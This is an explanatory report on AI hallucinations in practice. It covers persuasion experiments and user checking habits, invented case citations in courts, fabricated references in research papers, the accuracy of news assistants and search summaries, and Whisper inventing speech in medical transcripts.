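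Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 study, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants' ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

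When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its messages shrank from about 294 words to 55 and its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Its persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters coached on its methods. This fits the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, but the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

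### From short studies to habitual users

These experimenters assigned wording, labels and strategies at random, so they can establish that a longer explanation or an "I am sure" raises trust at first reading. Their results are weaker evidence about people who use a chatbot every day, ask questions that matter to them and can look up the answers. For example, Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and Warren and colleagues' participants judged a screenshot of somebody else's question.

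In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 habitual US users, about 95% said they verified some answers, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was searching for more information online. People may overstate how often they check, and they can't check an answer they don't think to doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer weakly. It also explains that records of real conversations can't settle the matter, because they show what users type next but little about what they believe or do later.

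When Warren and colleagues revealed the errors, average trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and the type of label no longer made a detectable difference. Programmers learn of an error when code fails to run, but someone who reads an invented date in a biography may never find out. Years of use may therefore make people more careful with a chatbot's code but no more careful with its facts.

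## Reports from use: courts, newsrooms, hospitals and research papers

Outside experiments, false statements go unnoticed unless somebody checks them, so the best records come from places where people have a reason to check. Lawyers look up the cases their opponents cite, and anyone can search for a paper in a reference list. By late November 2026, one researcher had found 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material. An audit of four research archives estimated that they received about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

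Neither number measures how reliable the tools are, because a count of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = uses × share of uses with an error × share of errors that someone finds and records

The number of known cases can rise even as the tools become more reliable. If use triples and the share of outputs with an error halves, the number of cases rises by half. To measure an error rate, researchers have to check a known set of outputs, or a fair sample of it. They have done this for research papers and news answers, but not for court filings.

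### Invented cases in court

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, but the two who filed the brief at first stood by them. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

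Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began listing such cases in April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, although it also includes some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and filings in which people used AI without trouble. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. For the United Kingdom, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists 76 confirmed or suspected cases.

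Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's list on 12 October 2026, when the list had 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The list is little help in choosing a tool. The tool is recorded in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but ChatGPT is also very widely used. Roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold specifically to lawyers.

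*Fletcher v. Experian*, which a federal appeals court decided in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to trace an error. The lawyer named two legal research services, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the false material. It fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". The court cited Charlotin's count of US cases involving lawyers, which then stood at 239. It had also considered but rejected a rule requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI.

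### Are court cases becoming rarer?

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert interviewed him. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He doubts that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, because he thinks there are relatively few cases.

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases from the summer and autumn. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gives his total at the start of April as a little over 1,200. Subtracting the later quarters from his November total gives about 1,400 cases up to the end of March, so he seems to have added well over a hundred of those after the April count.

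Courts may also be seeing more errors that are harder to catch. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations were still the most common type of error in the list by the end of 2025, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were common too. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Looking up the case title won't reveal an error like this because the case exists, so somebody has to read the case itself.

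Even so, a real fall would be good news, because AI use in court has been growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, that share excludes debt collection cases.

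That estimate depends heavily on method. One detector labelled anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore used filings from Charlotin's list as known examples of AI writing and estimated how many complaints resembled them more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. Carefully edited AI text might escape detection, so the true share could be higher. The study covers a few courts in one country, so it can't supply the missing denominator for Charlotin's worldwide list. But if AI use kept rising through 2026 while fake citations became less common, the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation must have fallen.

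*Pro Se Automation* found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in fiscal year 2025, up from about 11% for most of the previous two decades. These litigants make up most of the US entries in Charlotin's list, so more of them would mean more entries even if each used AI no less carefully than before.

### Checking citations, and who pays

Giving a model access to a legal database reduces hallucinations, but its output still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with search hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions, while GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. The tools have probably improved since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court addressed errors in a filing whose author admitted using CoCounsel, an AI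 product from the publisher of Westlaw. The court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

Programs that look up citations can catch an invented case in seconds, and Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers some for free. At least one US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule works only if lawyers do the checks. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more fake cases.

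Lawyers rarely pay much for these errors. Vaquill AI counted payments of more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, and the median payment is $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. In June 2026 another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

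The opposing side also has to spend time searching for decisions that don't exist. Judges sometimes order repayment, as in a Massachusetts insurance dispute that Law360 covered in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge ordered a lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs and barred him from the case, so his clients lost their lawyer. But Charlotin's list shows no payment at all in nearly three quarters of the US lawyer cases, and the opponents presumably paid for the checking themselves.

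### Invented references in research papers

Researchers can measure invented references much better than invented court cases, because they can download whole archives and check every reference. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

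Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove references to things other than academic work, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They didn't label individual references as fake, because a missing title may come from an obscure journal or contain a copying error. The share of missing titles was fairly stable until late 2022, so they took that as the normal level of error and attributed any excess to hallucination.

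By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trends held until December, the total for the year was 146,932 references. The timing alone doesn't prove language models were responsible, but papers whose wording suggested more AI use also had more missing titles.

Other audits have checked individual references, usually by searching automatically and then examining the suspicious ones by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered every paper from three large language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% to 2.59%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes how the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading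 venue for AI research, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers.

In medicine, Maxim Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. They checked identifiers as well as titles and validated the results by hand, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that invented references appeared in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A smaller study, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), found invented references in 2.3% of papers at a 2026 conference on computing education.

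| Audit | Papers or references checked | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | References in four archives, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
| Topaz and colleagues | Medical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% of papers |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% of papers |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers, 2026 | 2.3% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology papers, 2025 | 2.6% of papers |

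The arXiv papers in the largest audit averaged about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% of references means roughly 12 invented references per 100 papers. GPTZero confirmed only about 2 per 100 papers at NeurIPS. Careful confirmation misses some fakes, while a statistical excess may include some real but unusual references, so the true figure could well lie between the two. The audits agree much more closely on the direction of the trend.

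### When the detector is wrong

Errors in an audit can produce alarming results. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models pointed to works that did not exist. After a reader questioned the figures, he repeated the audit and replaced the paper. The new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reported 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

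His program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces broke valid identifiers. None of the 939 citations he had first counted as phantoms turned out to be invented. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained 9 of the 13 real fabrications.

The 17% error doesn't invalidate the audit of 111 million references. If a program misreads the same share of references before and after ChatGPT's release, subtracting the earlier level removes the error. The method would go wrong only if ordinary problems had also become more common since 2022, for example because authors now cite more unusual sources.

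Most of the fabrications İlter found mixed real and false details. One gave the correct arXiv number for the well-known paper Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only checks whether the number exists would accept it. His automated comparison of authors caught two of the nine mixtures, and he found the others by reading the entries.

Automatic checks for invented references raise many false alarms, so a conference that punished authors without a human check would punish many innocent ones. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers automatically, but checking by hand confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Checkers confirmed an invented reference in about 5% of papers with a single suspicious reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The organisers of ICLR 2026, another AI conference, screened references automatically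 and rejected papers with confirmed inventions before review. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), they reported a significant number of false alarms.

Without such screening, most invented references get through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also followed bioRxiv papers into journals and found that 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review. Some invented references then appear in Google Scholar because other papers have cited them. The audit could therefore undercount them, since it accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it.

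Comparing citations from several models can remove many invented ones before they reach a paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when it kept only those given by at least three models. Like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA, this works because models rarely invent the same paper independently. It would also discard some real papers that only one model knows.

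### News, search summaries and customer service

News organisations have measured how often chatbots get their reporting wrong. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

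They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with 31% of answers having missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and out-of-date facts. The widely quoted 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate, because it could include correct answers that gave no source.

Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The journalists started from a known set of answers, so these are true rates for the questions they chose. But the broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and were judging how the chatbots treated their own work. The answers also date from May and June 2025, before any of today's leading models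 were released.

Errors in published news are much harder to count. In June 2026, Techdirt carried an article by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. The site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. EFF could recognise the names as false because it knew its own staff, but ordinary readers did not. Nobody outside the site knows how many of its articles contain similar inventions.

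Many people now get answers from summaries above search results, or from chatbots that search. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, was an early audit of these systems. People checked answers from four of them, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, against the pages cited. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

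The answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. One likely reason is that a system that copies closely from its sources will be accurate but may not answer the question well. The 2023 systems are long out of date, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to current search summaries. But in the HalluHard tests, models with web search still cited real pages that didn't contain the claims attributed to them.

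Companies' customer-service chatbots also give false answers. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him damages. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) cites the ruling as a rejection of the defence that the AI was to blame. The case is also an example of the accountability that Bender and colleagues asked about in 2021, although the passenger had to bring a legal claim to get it.

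### Invented speech in medical notes

Hallucination also occurs in speech-to-text software. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed recordings. It writes a transcript one piece of a word at a time, predicting each piece from the sound and the words so far. During a silence, the sound provides little information, and Whisper can add likely words that nobody said.

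*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, compared Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with what the speakers had said. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one, a speaker was describing a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false details about a person.

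Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do. An average error rate would hide this, because one invented sentence in a hundred recordings adds few wrong words to the total. It would also hide the difference between a misheard word, which often looks odd, and a fluent invented sentence that a reader has no reason to doubt.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a note-taking tool from the company Nabla that was based on Whisper, although OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for important decisions. Nabla had adapted the model for medical language and expected doctors to check their notes. It also deleted the original recordings to protect patients' data, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said.

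Nabla estimated that its tool had been used for about 7 million medical visits. Multiplying that by 1% would not give a reliable count of false notes, because the tool used an adapted model, doctors' conversations differ from the recordings in the study, and doctors will have corrected some errors. The harm to patients is unknown and may remain so because the recordings of the visits were deleted.

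Developers can now reduce the problem by using software to detect and remove silences before the model receives the audio. OpenAI also released newer transcription models in 2025, which it said made fewer word errors than Whisper. But medical note-taking tools summarise the conversation as well as transcribing it, which can introduce more errors. According to a CBC report from May 2026, reposted on home.social, an audit in Ontario found incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information from AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors. The errors emerged while the province was choosing which tools to buy, when somebody could still compare the notes with the conversations.
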